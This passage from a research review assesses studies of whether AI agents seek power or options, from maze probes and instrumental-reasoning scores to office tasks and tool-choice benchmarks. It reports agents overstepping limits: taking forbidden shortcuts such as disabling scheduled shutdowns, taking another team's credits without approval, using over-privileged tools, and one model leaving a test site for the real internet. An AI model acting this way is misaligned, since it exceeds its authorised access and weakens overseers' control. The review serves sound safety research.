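The researchers also probed the model's activations for information about the maze. A non-linear probe correctly identified the contents of about 70–75% of squares, while a linear probe identified 39% in 11-by-11 mazes. The non-linear probe placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the true maze would have been right in the maze the probe recovered. Many of the agent's mistakes may therefore come from an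 inaccurate representation of the maze rather than from a second goal.

Another probe predicted the agent's next move 66% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% from those recorded before. At best, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly about 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The network thus encodes a rough map and a short plan, which could help in working out what the agent can reach. But the map probe's categories didn't include the key, and the researchers didn't probe for the number of squares within reach.

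### Knowing which options matter without using them

A model can represent information about options but hardly use it. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave four language models 500 turns of Little Alchemy 2, the game in which human players favoured elements that lead to many others. OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, discovered 177 elements on average. People discovered 42, GPT-4o 35, Llama-3.1-70B 25 and Llama-3.1-8B 9.

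Pan and colleagues then estimated how much each player's choices depended on how rarely the player had used an element and on how many new elements it was likely to lead to. The weight on likely new elements was close to zero for every model except o1, whose weight was higher than people's.

Llama-3.1-70B nevertheless carried some information about how useful each element would be. Pan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features, to find the feature that best tracked an element's future usefulness. This feature was at layer 72 of 80 and had a correlation of 0.55 with usefulness. The features that best predicted the model's choice were near the start of the network, so they suggest that the model chooses before it has processed how useful each element will be. When they set the usefulness feature to zero, the model's small preference for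 useful elements shrank, which suggests that the feature slightly affected its choices.

These models are now old, and o1's results suggest that the failure did not last. But doing well in the game requires favoring elements that lead to others, so o1's preference for them, like the human players', isn't evidence of a drive for options.

### What models write about power

Some evaluations score what a model writes about an imaginary situation. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used this approach to track OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The model first learned to imitate worked examples. Preference tuning then taught it to favour better answers over worse ones, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for answers that software could check, such as those in mathematics and coding.

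The researchers gave 76 prompts to 16 of these copies, or checkpoints. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 1 for signs of behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-replicating or deceiving people. The researchers counted scores of at least 0.5 as instrumental reasoning.

| Checkpoint | Replies with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| Before preference tuning and reinforcement learning | 25.0% |
| After preference tuning | 38.2% |
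| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of training | 11.8% |

A larger 32-billion-parameter model in the same family went from 35.5% at the first of these stages to 22.4% at the last.

Much of the rise came from preference tuning, before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may also be partly luck, since the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275, and a single reply changes it by 1.3 points. The overall fall during training is more reliable. Between the first and last checkpoints, 13 prompts stopped producing replies that GPT-4o flagged and only three started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

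A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of replies on average, ranging from 55.3% at step 200 to 88.2% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues call this agreement moderate and advise caution about the absolute rates, but their figures suggest a bigger problem, which is that Gemini flagged almost nothing. At 10 of the 16 checkpoints, the agreement is exactly 100% minus the share of replies that GPT-4o flagged, as would happen in that case. At the first and last checkpoints, the average gap between the two judges' scores equals GPT-4o's own average score (0.303 and 0.224), as if Gemini had given nearly every reply a 0. The evidence for the rise and fall therefore comes from GPT-4o alone.

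Even perfect judging would not establish that the model had an internal goal. In one prompt, the model is put in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and is asked about steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A model that describes covert steps may only be answering the question. Its reply has no consequences, so it gives up nothing by describing them. The prompts also don't come in matched pairs that differ only in whether control is useful.

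A falling score is just as ambiguous, because the model may have lost an inclination or learned not to express it. The researchers also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, about 750 words, so a model that had learned to reason at greater length could have reached the limit before proposing anything. Training rewarded mathematics, code and similar tasks, which gave the model little incentive to acquire money or access. The result is therefore weak evidence about Turner's prediction, which concerns systems trained on long tasks that require such resources.

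### Making a shortcut useless

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) addresses motive more directly because its agents had to act and the researchers varied whether the action was useful. The study uses seven office-like tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down services and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the agent can disable a scheduled shutdown, use an account with more privileges or leave hidden notes for future sessions.

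The researchers tried to make the situations realistic and avoided nudging the agents towards the shortcut. Ten models attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked what the agent had changed on the machine, so the score didn't depend on how the agent described its own conduct. It took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The counts for each version, some of them calculated from the reported percentage differences, are:

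| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
| Rules vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, with the official route blocked | 37 |

The two versions that allow the shortcut are the most informative about motive because they differ only in whether the shortcut is useful. Agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. This drop is expected if their motive was instrumental. An agent that valued extra credits or a longer-running machine for its own sake would still have had a reason to take the shortcut when it didn't help.

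A small option bonus could still have gone undetected. The useless shortcut takes extra steps, which may deter an agent that only weakly prefers it. Some shortcuts, such as forging a submission, also add few options. With one case in 210, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%.

When the official route was blocked, agents usually tried it before taking the shortcut. A review of the 86 cases confirmed that 83 were shortcuts taken to complete the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. In one run of the credits task, the team was 500 credits short, and the model GLM-5.1 took exactly 500 from the other team. An agent that wanted credits for their own sake would have had reason to take more. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

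The rates also differed greatly between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. In a follow-up on three tasks with the official route blocked, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when reminded to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that they recorded the models' behaviour and not their underlying goals, but the pattern is more consistent with agents that overstep to finish a task than with agents that collect resources whenever they can.

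### Taking more than the task needs

An agent with an option bonus should sometimes acquire access or resources that its task doesn't require. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) looked for this behavior in seven models that worked as administrators of a Linux computer. Across 2,800 tasks, another language model flagged 51 cases of power-seeking (1.82%), and human reviewers rejected 11 of them. With those 11 removed, the rates for individual models ranged from 0 to about 5.6%.

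Excess can also come from confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but it often started the next task in the queue before anyone had assigned it, guessing from the task's name what to do. Excess was more common in tasks that took more turns. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks with 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those with five or fewer. Threatening to terminate a model if it failed too many tasks did not raise the average rate, which was 1% with the threat alone and 2% without it. The judge did not flag unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, so Azarm and colleagues could have missed mild cases.

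A cleaner test gives the agent several tools that can all do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) includes 544 such scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three that have privileges the task doesn't need. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel system or a tool that uses master credentials to rewrite every company directory. The first call to an ordinary tool returned a temporary error. A choice counted as over-privileged if the agent used a tool with extra privileges before trying all three ordinary ones.

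Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios, including Qwen3-8B at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. A high rate need not mean that a model is motivated by power itself, as GPT-5.2's 53 cases illustrate. It chose a powerful tool straight away in only five, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors make agents doubt the weaker tools. If so, the agent chooses a powerful tool because it expects that tool to work. Most models also chose tools that bypass checks or use administrator authority more often than tools that affect more users or systems, as one would expect from an agent trying to get past an obstacle.

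Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a privilege label to each tool in the same scenarios, such as "administer, cost 9/10". Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 points, while labels giving an irrelevant response time had no such effect. If privilege itself attracted the models, making it more visible should have led them to use the powerful tools more.

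This counts against a simple attraction to power, but the word "cost" makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that avoids anything costly would respond in the same way. On most models, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until each ordinary one had failed once, even though a second attempt would have worked. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege necessary was more effective. In the best case, the share of scenarios that a model completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

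None of these experiments measured how much an agent would give up for extra privileges. Parkinson and colleagues also ran a version in which every tool worked the first time, and researchers could adapt it to measure this, much like the test with people. They could assure the agent that the ordinary tools are reliable, make the powerful ones slower, and vary the delay. An agent that still chose the powerful tools would be accepting a delay for access it didn't need.

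### Influence and the wish for it

Researchers can also estimate how much influence an agent has without setting it a particular test. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, present a method called EELMA, which they first released in 2025. It estimates

effective empowerment = average over states s of I(A; S* | s),

where A is the agent's action and S* is its state a random number of steps later, with nearer states more likely. Unlike ordinary empowerment, this version uses the choices the agent actually makes.

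In text, the same state can have many descriptions, so counting states doesn't work well. EELMA converts each description into a list of numbers and trains two scoring functions to pick the real later description out from decoys. One function receives only the current description, and the other also receives the action. If knowing the action makes the real later description much easier to pick out, the action had a large influence, so EELMA estimates influence as the average difference between the two scores.

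In small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values can be calculated, the empowerment estimates ranked states in nearly the right order (correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). Agents with higher effective empowerment also tended to perform better. In one grid world, an agent's empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when it was no longer prompted to reason before acting. On three of four simulated websites, empowerment correlated with the agents' average reward (0.83 to 0.94), although the comparison covered only four models.

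A high EELMA score can also come from incompetence. On one customer-service benchmark, small models invented invalid commands and got back varied error messages, and EELMA counted that variety as influence. On a simulated copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site for the real internet in about 40% of runs, which increased the variety of pages it reached but didn't help with its tasks.

The example building shows why one can't infer a motive from the score. Suppose an agent with no option bonus receives A, B and C as its goal equally often. Over many runs, it leaves the hub by each door a third of the time, so its one-step effective empowerment there is 1.58 bits. A second agent has such a large option bonus that it always waits in the hub. Its action never varies, so its effective empowerment there is 0, despite its stronger drive for options.

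EELMA may be more useful for finding moments worth testing. In one experiment, agents had to find a password on a hidden page and log in as an administrator. Valid login entries averaged 0.268 bits of estimated empowerment and invalid ones −0.094. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the approximation. The agents needed to log in to do their tasks, and Song and colleagues note that high empowerment need not mean power-seeking. To test for such a drive, researchers could put everything the agent needs on a public page, make this clear to the agent, and see whether it still looks for the password.

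### How far each study gets

The numbers in the table refer to the four claims about an agent: it (1) carries information about optionality, (2) uses that information, (3) uses it only when doing so helps the current goal, or (4) uses it even when doing so doesn't help. None of these language-model studies establishes claim 4.

| Study | Claim it reaches | Main obstacle to going further |
|---|---|---|
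| *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* | Part of 1: a rough map and short plans | The useless key added no options |
| Pan and colleagues | 1, and weakly 2 | The game rewarded finding new elements |
| Alparslan and colleagues | None | Replies had no consequences for the model |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Behavioural support for 2 and 3 | A small bonus might not outweigh the extra steps |
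| Azarm and colleagues | None | Excess also came from confusion |
| Yang and colleagues | None | Errors gave agents a reason to distrust weaker tools |
| Parkinson and colleagues | 2, for information about privilege | Labels described privilege as a cost |
| Song and colleagues | None | The score measures influence, whatever its purpose |
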